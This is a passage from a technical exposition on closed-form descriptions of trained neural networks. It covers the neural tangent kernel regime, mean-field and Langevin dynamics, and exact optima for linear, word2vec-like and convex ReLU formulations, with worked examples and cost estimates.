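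The same solve gives the weights. If β = Θ(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)), with Θ computed from the actual finite network, then the linear approximation ends training at

v = v₀ + β₁∇f(x₁) + … + βₙ∇f(xₙ)

One can draw random weights, compute n lists of slopes, solve one system of equations and add the result to those weights, without descent. Like a single gradient step, this uses only the slopes at the starting weights. Using the resulting weights in the real network adds a further error of order 1/√m.

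If training stops early, at time t, Θ(X, X)⁻¹(I − e^(−Θt)) replaces the inverse in the formula. Each eigenvector of the table Θ(X, X) is a pattern of labels that the network learns at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the network learns the first pattern, which is nearly constant across the digits, about 42 times as fast as the second. Stopping early leaves the slow patterns partly unlearned, much as a ridge penalty does.

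### Two training examples

Let the training inputs be x₁ = (1, 0) with label 1 and x₂ = (0, 1) with label 0. For ReLU units and two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, measured in radians, the expectations can be worked out exactly:

Θ(x, x′) = [sin θ + 2(π − θ)cos θ]/(2π)

This equals 1 at 0 degrees, 0.643 at 45 degrees and 0.159 at 90 degrees. The table Θ(X, X) therefore has 1 on the diagonal and 0.159 elsewhere. If we assume for now that f₀ is zero, solving the two equations gives the coefficients 1.026 and −0.163. The second is negative because it has to cancel the amount by which the correction at x₁ raises the output at x₂, where the label is 0. At the input halfway between the two, 45 degrees from each, the trained network returns 0.643 × 1.026 − 0.643 × 0.163 = 0.555.

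The same calculation with the NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the output layer, gives 0.573. Training the hidden weights as well made little difference here.

Treated as one vector, the weights move a total distance of 1.01 at any width. A network with 10,000 units has 30,000 weights, and its starting weight vector has a norm of about 173. A typical weight therefore moves by 0.006, compared with a typical starting size of 1. At 100 units, it would move by 0.06.

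Restoring f₀, the untrained network's output, makes the prediction depend on the random start. If the untrained network returns 0.3 at x₁, −0.5 at x₂ and 0.1 at the halfway input, which are typical values for this draw, the corrections are 0.7 and 0.5, and the trained network returns 0.1 + 0.555 × (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.77 at the halfway input. Over all random starts, its output there has mean 0.555 and standard deviation 0.26, although every network fits both examples exactly. Researchers often remove this randomness by pairing each hidden unit with a copy that has the same hidden weights and the opposite output weight, which makes f₀ exactly zero.

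### Which trained network the formula matches

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved the match for ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. For any tolerance ε and a given test input, a wide enough network's prediction after training is within ε of the kernel prediction, with high probability over the random initial weights. A width above a certain polynomial in the number of examples, the depth, 1/ε and the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X) is enough. They multiply the network's output by a small constant to keep f₀ close to zero.

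The formula therefore matches the trained network's test error up to ε, as well as its training fit. But the theorem assumes infinitesimally small steps, squared error, no weight decay and a width that depends on the dataset, and engineers seldom train networks that way. With cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, the kernel still governs training, but the equation has no closed-form solution, so one has to integrate it numerically. Convolutional networks trained in the ordinary way also tend to classify images more accurately than their kernels do.

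The formula therefore constructs, without training, a very wide trained network in the kernel regime. In that regime, the features are the slopes of the network's output with respect to its weights at initialization, so they don't depend on the labels.

### What puts a network in the kernel regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model with adjustable parameters trains this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, so width isn't the underlying cause. They called this behaviour lazy training.

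A model with one weight shows why. Let f = α(w² − 1), start at w = 1, where f is 0, and train towards the label 1. With α = 1, the weight has to reach √2, and the slope of f grows by 41% on the way. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005 and the slope changes by half a percent, so the model is practically linear throughout training.

For squared error, Chizat and colleagues measure this with the quantity

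κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖²

where Df is the first derivative with respect to the weights and D²f the second. Training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1. In the one-weight model κ = 1/(2α), or 0.5 and 0.005 in the two cases. If a two-layer network multiplies its sum over units by α(m), then κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). Dividing by √m makes both terms shrink with width, while dividing by m leaves the second at order 1, which is why the hidden weights can keep moving under that scaling.

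Large starting weights have the same effect as a large output multiplier. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling all the initial weights multiplies the output by four. Chizat and colleagues trained such networks on data generated by a network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. At large widths m, test error was high when they scaled the output by 1/√m but stayed close to zero when they scaled it by 1/m.

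The learning rate must also be small. The theorem of Lee and colleagues requires it to be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Θ(X, X). In the example with two training points, the eigenvalues are 0.841 and 1.159, so the threshold is 1. Somewhat above the threshold, a wide network can still train successfully, but it first moves to a region where the error surface is flatter, and the starting kernel no longer describes it. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that weight decay also breaks the match, even at large width. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while the ridge penalty in the kernel formula pulls them towards their random starting values.

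### How the match fails at finite width

Theory and experiment differ greatly on how wide a network must be to reach the kernel regime. Zhu's proof, which has explicit constants, guarantees it at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ hidden units for a tanh network and 16 training examples with eight input numbers each. For 32 examples with 16 numbers each, the guarantee needs 10¹⁶ units or more. Only a few hundred million units are needed to make the starting kernel close to its limit. The rest are needed to guarantee that the kernel doesn't drift, and the width this takes grows as the fourth power of the number of examples.

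These widths are sufficient, but experiments suggest that much smaller ones are too. Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a ReLU network on 256 images, using five hidden layers of 2,048 units, roughly a trillionth of the width in Zhu's bounds. Its loss curves agreed well with those of the linear approximation. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on four points of a circle, and even at width 50 the spread of trained outputs over random initializations was close to the predicted one.

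Finite networks depart from the formula in two ways. At width m, their starting kernel differs from the infinite-width one by order 1/√m, as any random-feature kernel does. The kernel then drifts during training, and in the measurements of Lee and colleagues (2019) the drift was closer to order 1/m. For networks of moderate width, the first error is therefore larger, and the kernel computed from the actual starting weights predicts training better than the exact infinite-width kernel. The first error can also reduce accuracy. When Arora and colleagues replaced the exact kernel with one computed from random convolutional networks with 128 channels (the convolutional counterpart of width), accuracy on a two-class image task could drop by 5%.

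More training examples increase the mismatch at a fixed width, as Lee and colleagues (2019) also found, so the network has to widen as the dataset grows.

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels to tell airplanes from frogs. The kernel table generally rotated further from its starting direction during training as the ratio of layers to channels increased. With small initial weights and 256 channels, the initial kernel varied little between random draws at any depth, but its rotation during training grew tenfold as they added layers.

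In the shallower convolutional networks, the kernel hardly rotated but changed considerably in size. The change in size matters less than a rotation would, because multiplying Θ by a constant changes the speed of training but not Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

Even at infinite width, the kernel's solution stops depending on the data as the number of layers grows. St-Arnaud (2025) showed in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that ReLU networks avoid this if depth and stopping time are scaled together in the right way.

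### The cost of the exact solution

The formula replaces all of training with a matrix of n² scores and a linear solve that takes about n³/3 operations. The table below assumes eight bytes per number and a machine that performs 10¹² operations a second.

| Training examples | Memory for the scores | Operations to solve | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 seconds |
| 50,000 | 20 GB | 4 × 10¹³ | 42 seconds |
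| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 days |
| 10,000,000 | 800 TB | 3 × 10²⁰ | 11 years |

Memory is usually the first limit. *Large-scale Kernel Methods and Applications to Lifelong Robot Learning*, a 2019 thesis, put the practical limit for holding the full table in main memory at around 100,000 examples.

For a fully connected network with 2,048 hidden units and inputs of 3,072 numbers, the size of a small colour image, one epoch over 50,000 examples takes on the order of 3 × 10¹¹ operations. The exact solve takes about as many operations as 130 epochs, so the two methods are comparable. At a million examples, the solve takes as many operations as 53,000 epochs. The ratio grows with the square of the number of examples, so on large datasets gradient descent needs much less computation to find nearly the same function in the kernel regime.

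Computing the scores can take far more computation than solving the system of equations that uses them. For a convolutional network that averages over all positions in the image before its output layer, each score requires comparing every pixel of one image with every pixel of the other, at every layer. For two images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about a million comparisons per layer. Lee and colleagues (2020) needed around 1,200 GPU hours to compute such a kernel for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) solved systems with up to five million examples, and computing the kernel still took the most computation.

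The arithmetic must also be precise. The smallest eigenvalues of these tables shrink quickly as examples are added, and inverting a table magnifies any rounding error in them. Lee and colleagues (2020) found that four-byte numbers fail for the image-averaging kernels at around 10,000 examples. They estimated that eight-byte numbers would be enough up to about 10¹⁰ examples.

Unlike a trained network, which can make predictions without its training data, the kernel predictor needs the score between each new input and all n examples, so its size and the time per prediction grow with the dataset.

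## The infinite-width limit in which hidden weights move

Dividing the output by the width m instead of √m takes a network out of the kernel regime, so its hidden weights keep moving at any width. The trained network still has a formula, but the unknown appears on both sides of it.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

Write θ = (a, w) for all the weights of one hidden unit, or neuron, and h_θ(x) = aσ(w·x) for its output. The network is

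f(x) = (1/m)[h_θ₁(x) + … + h_θₘ(x)]

The slope of f with respect to any single weight is now of order 1/m, so gradient descent needs a learning rate proportional to m, which moves each weight by an amount of order 1 at any width. The untrained output shrinks as 1/√m, so the random term f₀ in the NTK formula disappears. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) illustrates the difference with a target built from two hidden directions. Under the 1/m scaling, the neurons travel far from their starting points and line up with those directions.

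The order of the neurons doesn't affect f. The network depends only on which neurons it contains and in what proportions, which is a probability distribution ρ over θ:

f(x; ρ) = ∫ h_θ(x) ρ(θ) dθ

A network of m units is the special case in which ρ puts a mass of 1/m on each of m points. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved under mild conditions that the lowest error an m-unit network can reach is within a constant times 1/m of the lowest error over all distributions.

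### Gradient descent as a flow

Let R(ρ) be the average squared error of f(x; ρ). Moving a little mass onto neurons with weights θ changes R at a rate set by

δR/δρ(θ) = (2/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; ρ) − yᵢ) h_θ(xᵢ)

This function is the first variation of R, and it acts as a landscape over the space of neurons. It is low where a neuron's output correlates with what the current network is missing. Gradient descent moves every neuron downhill on this landscape, so the distribution obeys

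∂ρ_t/∂t = ∇·(ρ_t ∇ δR/δρ)

The velocity of a neuron at θ is −∇δR/δρ(θ), and multiplying it by ρ_t gives the amount of mass flowing past θ. The divergence, ∇·, measures the net flow into or out of each small region. Mass can only move between neighboring regions. The landscape δR/δρ changes as the neurons move, because it depends on f, which depends on all of them.

Mei and colleagues derived this equation for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. They used each example only once, so their R is the error on new examples. The equation is accurate when the width is much larger than the number of weights per neuron, but their bound on the equation's error grows exponentially with training time. In one test, a network with 40 inputs and 800 neurons was trained to distinguish two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads, and the distribution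 of its weight sizes closely followed the prediction. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, independently derived the same limit in 2018.

### Convex in ρ but not in the weights

A mixture of two distributions gives the average of the two networks' outputs, since f(x; ρ) is linear in ρ. Squared error is convex in the output, so

R(½ρ + ½ρ′) ≤ ½R(ρ) + ½R(ρ′)

Averaging the weights of the XOR network's two orderings produced a useless network. But as distributions over neurons, the two orderings are identical, with half of the mass on each neuron, so averaging them changes nothing. Two solutions with different distributions can also be mixed safely, because the mixture keeps both sets of neurons instead of creating new ones halfway between.

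Convexity alone doesn't guarantee that gradient descent succeeds. Moving in a straight line from ρ towards a better ρ′ means removing mass in one place and creating it in another, but gradient descent can only move neurons continuously. If all neurons start out identical, they receive the same gradient and stay identical, so the network can't learn XOR, which no single ReLU neuron can compute. Mei and colleagues also built a less artificial failure using an activation function that dips before it rises. Two starting distributions that differed only in the size of the weights led to one small and one large final error.

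### What the convergence theorems assume

The theorem in Chizat and Bach (2018), *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, rules out such failures when the starting neurons cover enough of the space, which for ReLU-type networks means having neurons in every direction. A neuron's output must also scale in a regular way with its weights, as it does for a ReLU, where doubling both a and w quadruples the output. If the flow then converges to a distribution, that distribution is a global minimum of R.

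Chizat and Bach assume, without proving it, that the flow converges. Their result requires infinitely many neurons and a technical smoothness condition that is hard to check, and it gives no convergence rate. For ReLU, they must also rewrite the weights as signed squares, because the original network isn't differentiable everywhere.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. When the labels came from a network of four ReLU neurons, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several synthetic problems, gradient descent needed only slightly more neurons than the target contained. They compared gradient descent with fixing the neurons on a grid and optimising only the output weights. That problem is convex and easy to analyse, but the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

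### Adding noise gives an implicit formula

Suppose that each step of gradient descent also adds a small random number to every weight, with a strength set by τ, called the temperature. Let R now include a penalty λ∫‖θ‖²ρ(θ)dθ on large weights. The noisy flow minimises

R(ρ) + τ∫ρ(θ) log ρ(θ) dθ

The second term is the negative entropy, which is large when ρ is concentrated. It is strictly convex, so there is only one minimiser ρ*. At the minimum, shifting a little mass from one θ to another can't change the total to first order, so δR/δρ(θ) + τ log ρ*(θ) must have the same value at every θ. Solving for ρ* gives

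ρ*(θ) ∝ exp(−(1/τ) δR/δρ(θ))

where the first variation on the right is evaluated at ρ* itself. Writing rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; ρ*) for the errors that remain after training, the formula becomes

ρ*(θ) ∝ exp(−λ‖θ‖²/τ) · exp((2/(τn)) Σᵢ rᵢ h_θ(xᵢ))

The first factor is a normal distribution, the usual choice for random features. The second gives more weight to neurons whose outputs correlate with the remaining errors. If the errors were all zero, only the normal distribution would remain, and neurons drawn from it have an average output of zero. So at any positive temperature the network must have some error on the training examples, unless all the labels are zero.

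A small case shows why the formula is only implicit. Take one example with the label 0.8, set λ = 0, and allow a neuron only two settings, one that outputs +1 and one that outputs −1. With τ = 1, the formula reduces to

f = tanh(2(0.8 − f))

Solving the equation gives f = 0.515. Starting from 0 and repeatedly substituting each value back into the equation gives 0.92, −0.24, 0.97 and −0.33, and the swings widen until the values alternate between about −0.34 and 0.98. Moving only halfway to the new value each time gives 0.46, 0.53, 0.51 and 0.52, and the values converge to the solution. At τ = 0.1 the solution is 0.751, which is closer to the label, but halfway steps no longer converge. The iteration then converges only if each step covers less than about a fifth of the distance to the new value.

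### Solving it by iteration

The standard method, mean-field Langevin dynamics, updates every neuron by

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η∇δR/δρ(θⱼ) + √(2τη) ξⱼ

where ξⱼ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. On a fixed landscape V(θ), this rule is an old method for drawing samples from exp(−V/τ). Here the landscape is recomputed from the current neurons at every step. The rule is therefore noisy gradient descent on a wide network, so the usual way of solving the formula is to train.

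*Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, 2022) gives a short proof that the distance from the optimum shrinks exponentially in time for any positive temperature. The proof compares ρ with the distribution obtained by substituting ρ into the right-hand side of the formula. In a small tanh network, these two distributions approached ρ* from opposite sides, because the starting value was 0 and its substitute was 0.92, on either side of 0.515. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) independently proves exponential convergence and shows that the method still works if the noise decreases on a suitable schedule.

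*Particle Dual Averaging* (Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, 2020) samples neurons from a fixed landscape in an inner loop, then updates the landscape in an outer loop. The inner loop has an explicit target distribution, so this is closer to solving an equation than to ordinary training, although the sampler still uses gradients.

### A trained network without training

Anyone who could sample from ρ* would not need to train the network. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes how the joint distribution of the neurons in a wide network trained with noise approaches that of independent draws from ρ*. Drawing m neurons from ρ* and averaging their outputs would therefore reproduce the trained network, in both fit and test error, up to a squared difference of order 1/m. Barron's existence proof uses the same averaging argument with a distribution derived from the target.

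*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) describes ρ* when the inputs are normally distributed and the target depends on a few hidden directions. At low temperature, the hidden weights concentrate in spikes near those directions, even though the entropy term penalises concentration. The spikes appear only below a temperature of order 1. With one hidden direction, the squared test error falls as d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. These results require the activation function to match the target's own nonlinearity, and the paper gives counterexamples when it doesn't.

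They also proved that, given the distribution of hidden weights, the optimal output weights solve a least-squares problem with a penalty similar to that of ridge regression. This is almost the random-features method, with a better sampling distribution. Only that distribution remains to be found, and it depends on the data only through n numbers, the remaining errors rᵢ. Nitanda and colleagues (2022) showed that these numbers, up to a constant factor, solve a concave maximisation problem with one unknown per training example. The maximisation problem also gives a lower bound on the best achievable objective, so one can check how close a candidate ρ is to optimal without knowing ρ*.

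If the errors were known, one could sample neurons without gradients by drawing them from the normal distribution and keeping each with a probability proportional to the second factor in the formula. If no neuron's output exceeds 1 in absolute value and the average error is 0.1, this method keeps at least one candidate in 55 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, the guaranteed fraction falls to one in 2 × 10¹⁷.

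### The cost of computing ρ*

Mean-field Langevin dynamics needs relatively few neurons. Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023), in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, proved that about 1/ε neurons are enough to come within ε of the optimum, and that the errors from finite width, finite steps and random subsets of the data don't build up over time. By their count, particle dual averaging needs about 1/ε² neurons, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

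Lowering the temperature τ reduces the error caused by noise but increases the guaranteed time. Mei and colleagues show that noise adds at most a constant times τD to the error, where D is the number of weights per neuron, so τ of order ε/D keeps the extra error to order ε. But the time guaranteed by Nitanda and colleagues (2022) grows as e^(c/τ) for some constant c. If c were 1, lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise this factor from 22,000 to 485 million. Combining the two bounds gives a time exponential in D. Mei and colleagues reach the same general estimate, but they note that the time doesn't depend on D for some problems and is in fact exponential for others.

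At low temperature, ρ* concentrates where the landscape is lowest, so sampling from it means finding the best neuron to add. Chizat and Bach point out that this search is NP-hard in general for activations such as ReLU, though it may be easy for particular kinds of data.

Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024) proved in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* that, for targets that depend on a few directions, the number of examples needed grows almost linearly with an effective dimension. This dimension can be far smaller than the number of inputs when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. In the worst case, the compute still grows exponentially with the effective dimension, but under some conditions, restricting the weights to a curved space such as a sphere makes the time polynomial. Training in this setting needs relatively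 few examples but a lot of computation, so a construction that replaces it has to save computation.

Most of this theory covers networks with one hidden layer. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the potential of distributional optimisation for deep learning as still poorly understood.

### Between the two limits

The two limits are points in a family. Multiply the sum over neurons by m^(−s), with s between ½ and 1. Every slope is then of order m^(−s), and the output changes at a normal speed if the learning rate is of order m^(2s−1). Each weight moves by the product of the two, m^(s−1):

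| Exponent s | Movement of a weight at m = 10,000 | At m = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ (NTK) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| ¾ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 (mean field) | 1 | 1 |

For s below 1, the movement of the hidden weights vanishes as the network widens, so the limit is a kernel method, though the network approaches it more slowly. For s above 1, the output could reach the labels only if the weights grew with width.

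Greg Yang and Edward Hu proved a general version for networks of any depth in *Tensor Programs IV* (2021). They let each layer's multiplier, starting variance and learning rate scale with their own powers of the width. Every choice that trains stably and changes the function leads to either a kernel limit or feature learning, but never both. One choice that learns features is the maximal update parametrisation, in which every layer changes its features as much as it can without the output blowing up. With one hidden layer, it gives the mean-field limit. For deeper networks, the limit has no closed formula like the NTK's and has to be computed by following training step by step.

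### How features form

Even one gradient step can change the features if it is large enough. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) analysed one step on random hidden weights, followed by ridge regression on fresh examples. The labels depended on one hidden direction w*. When the learning rate is proportional to the number of inputs d, as in the maximal update scaling, each neuron's hidden weights become approximately their original random values plus a push along w*, whose size is proportional to the neuron's starting output weight. When the learning rate grows only as √d, the features still behave like the linear-plus-noise model of random features.

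Longer training is harder to analyse because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replaced the network with a simpler model. It multiplies the input by a trainable matrix, forms all products of the resulting numbers, and takes a weighted sum of those products. For normally distributed inputs and simple polynomial targets, its training reduces to a few ordinary differential equations. For a target equal to one rescaled input, they are

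da/dt = (1 − cab)·cb and db/dt = (1 − cab)·ca

where a measures how strongly the model stretches that input, b is its output weight, and c is a constant fixed by the activation function and the data. Since b starts at zero and a starts small, each grows at a rate proportional to the other. The error hardly changes at first, then drops quickly. Feature learning in this model is the growth of a.

The equations also predict how long each target takes to learn. With c = 1 and a starting at 0.01, the linear target takes about 5.3 units of time, the square of one input about 111, and the product of two different inputs about 157. For a target such as z₁ + z₁z₂, learning the first term stretches z₁, which speeds up learning of the second term, so the error falls in steps.

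Turnbull and colleagues found that real two-layer networks roughly followed these curves, including the factor of √2 between the last two times. They didn't derive the model from the network through controlled approximations, and they call the agreement a surprise. The model treats all neurons alike, so it can't describe neurons that specialise in particular inputs, and its predictions are less accurate where specialisation matters.

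## Exact formulas for optimal weights, and why a perfect fit is not enough

The infinite-width formulas describe the network that gradient descent would reach. A few kinds of network have a stronger result at ordinary widths, an exact solution for the weights with the lowest possible error.

### Linear networks

A network with one hidden layer and no activation function computes f(x) = ABx, where B contains the hidden weights and A the output weights. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, AB can equal any matrix W, so finding the best weights is a least-squares problem. Its solution, as Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023) recall in *Geometric Structure of Shallow Neural Networks and Constructive L² Cost Minimization*, is

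W = Y·Pen[X]

The columns of X are the inputs, the columns of Y are the correct answers, and Pen[X] is the pseudoinverse of X, which equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ when XXᵀ is invertible.

A hidden layer with k units restricts AB to matrices of rank at most k, so the network can respond to at most k directions of the input. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the best ones. It writes W as s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the uᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors, as are the vᵢ, and the singular values sᵢ are positive and decreasing. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the sum of the first k terms is the closest matrix to W of rank k. If the input numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, these terms give the optimal network, in which row i of B is √sᵢ·vᵢᵀ and column i of A is √sᵢ·uᵢ. For other inputs, one truncates the fitted outputs WX in the same way and multiplies the result by Pen[X].

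The error isn't convex in A and B, but Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that, under mild assumptions, every local minimum is a global one. In some cases, even the path of gradient descent has a formula, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the conditions as squared error, orthogonal inputs and sufficiently small initial weights. A change of coordinates then turns the equations for the interacting weights into independent one-dimensional ones, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains, and the network learns each singular direction at its own rate.

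Linear functions are too simple for most tasks, but they are enough when each possible input has its own weight vector, as in word embeddings.

### Word embeddings from co-occurrence counts

A word embedding represents each word by a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings. The word2vec algorithm learns these lists as the hidden weights of a two-layer linear network, which it trains to distinguish pairs of words found near each other in text from pairs drawn at random. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for a close approximation of this network.

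Let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency with which words i and j occur together, PᵢPⱼ the frequency expected if words were independent, and s = wᵢ·wⱼ the product of their embeddings. Replacing word2vec's logarithms with their quadratic approximation around s = 0 gives each pair of words the loss

Pᵢⱼ(s²/4 − s) + PᵢPⱼ(s²/4 + s)

Completing the square turns this into ¼(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)(s − Mᵢⱼ)² plus a constant, where

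Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Each entry of M is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that appear together three times as often, and −2 for words that never do. Karkada and colleagues divide each pair's loss by Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ so that all pairs count equally. The total loss is then a constant times ‖WWᵀ − M‖², where row i of W is the embedding of word i. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the columns of the best W with d columns are the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

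The formula was tested on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and an embedding of 200 numbers for each word. One of the three tests was completing analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", and the other two compared the embeddings with human ratings of word similarity.

| Method | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained by gradient descent | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
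| Approximate loss, trained by gradient descent | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Eigenvectors of M | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Least-squares fit to PMI, negative values set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Least-squares fit to PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)). Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the inner products of word2vec's embeddings would equal PMI if the embeddings were long enough. PMI is minus infinity for pairs of words that never occur together, so a short embedding fitted to it by least squares wastes capacity on rare pairs. With M instead, the formula scores within two percentage points of word2vec on analogies. Building and factorising M took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, which Karkada and colleagues say is often faster than training word2vec.

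The formula requires the largest d eigenvalues to be positive, which holds in practice. It also requires a single embedding table, whereas word2vec has two. All pairs must be weighted equally, because with arbitrary weights the problem becomes weighted matrix factorisation, which is NP-hard. Karkada and colleagues did not test the formula at the scale of the best current embeddings. Computing the eigenvectors generally requires a numerical routine, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) notes.

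Much of the structure that makes analogies work is already in the word co-occurrence counts. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, present evidence that this structure appears in the top eigenvectors of the table Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ. It persists even when every word pair that illustrates an analogy is deleted from the text. Their statistical model of language reproduces both findings.

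### ReLU networks as a convex program

A ReLU unit is on for some training examples and off for others, and a fixed training set allows only finitely many such patterns. Within each pattern, the unit's output is linear in its weights. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) used this in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* to find the exact optimum of a two-layer ReLU network trained with weight decay of strength β.

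Let the rows of X now be the examples, and let D₁, …, D_P be the possible patterns, written as diagonal matrices with a 1 for each example that is on. A unit with pattern Dᵢ and output weight 1 contributes DᵢXv to the predictions, where v must satisfy (2Dᵢ − I)Xv ≥ 0 so that the pattern is right. If two units share a pattern and the sign of their output weights, adding their vectors gives one unit that does the work of both at no greater penalty. One positive vector vᵢ and one negative vector wᵢ per pattern are therefore enough, and the problem is to minimise

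½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to those constraints. This is convex. The penalty contains plain lengths because weight decay charges (β/2)(‖u‖² + a²) for a unit with hidden weights u and output weight a, and for a fixed product ‖u‖·|a| the charge is smallest when the two are equal. Each non-zero vᵢ therefore becomes a unit with hidden weights vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and output weight √‖vᵢ‖. Each non-zero wᵢ gives a unit in the same way, with a negative output weight.

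For XOR, three numbers describe each example: the two inputs and a constant 1 for the bias. Of the 16 on-off patterns for four examples, 14 are possible, so the program has 28 vectors and 84 unknowns. As β shrinks to zero, its solution approaches

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The lengths of the two vectors add up to 2.83, compared with 4.88 for the hand-written XOR network described earlier. Both networks fit all four examples.

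The theorem holds if the network has at least as many units as the program's solution uses, which is at most one more than the number of examples. The theorem also requires an activation function that scales with its input, as ReLU does. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) points out that the method doesn't readily extend to sigmoid, tanh or GeLU units.

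The convex program has to be solved iteratively rather than with a one-step formula, but the answer doesn't depend on the starting point. The program's dual also gives a bound on how far any network, including a trained one, is from the optimum. The number of patterns makes the program hard to solve. Pilanci and Ergen bound the work by a constant times d³r³(n/r)^(3r), where r is the rank of X. For 1,000 examples with ten inputs, this is about 10⁶⁶ operations. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reports that requiring most hidden weights to be zero greatly reduces the number of patterns.

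The usual remedy is to draw random weight vectors, record only their on-off patterns, and solve the program over those patterns. This resembles the random-features method, but the labels still determine the hidden weights within each pattern. According to *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026), Kim and Pilanci proved in 2024 that a relaxed version with sampled patterns comes within a logarithmic factor of the global optimum. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) applies sampled patterns to learning from human preferences.

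Pilanci and Ergen's experiments were small. On five data points with one input each, gradient descent sometimes got stuck when the network had 8 units, and more of its runs reached the optimum with 15 or 50 units. On 106 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, the convex program reached a lower training objective and a higher test accuracy than gradient descent, but the best version of the program used on-off patterns from a network trained by gradient descent.

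### Weights from class averages

Chen and Muñoz Ewald avoid both patterns and solvers by assuming that the data form clusters. Suppose each input has M numbers and belongs to one of Q classes, where Q ≤ M, and the class averages are linearly independent. Let X̄ be the matrix whose columns are these averages, and Y the matrix of labels, with one column per class.

The hidden weights are a rotation that lines up the space spanned by the class averages with the first Q hidden units. These units get a large positive bias, so every training example passes through the ReLU unchanged. The other M − Q units get a negative bias equal in size to the largest deviation from a class average, so they output zero, which discards the directions that don't distinguish the averages. The output layer removes the added bias and applies Y·Pen[X̄], which sends each class average exactly to its label.

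The remaining error comes from the spread within the classes. The root mean square of this error is at most ‖Y‖δ, where δ is the largest length of Pen[X̄]Δx over all deviations Δx of an example from its class average. For example, consider two classes with averages (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) and labels (1, 0) and (0, 1). If no example is further than 1 from its class average, the root mean square error is at most 0.1, however many examples there are.

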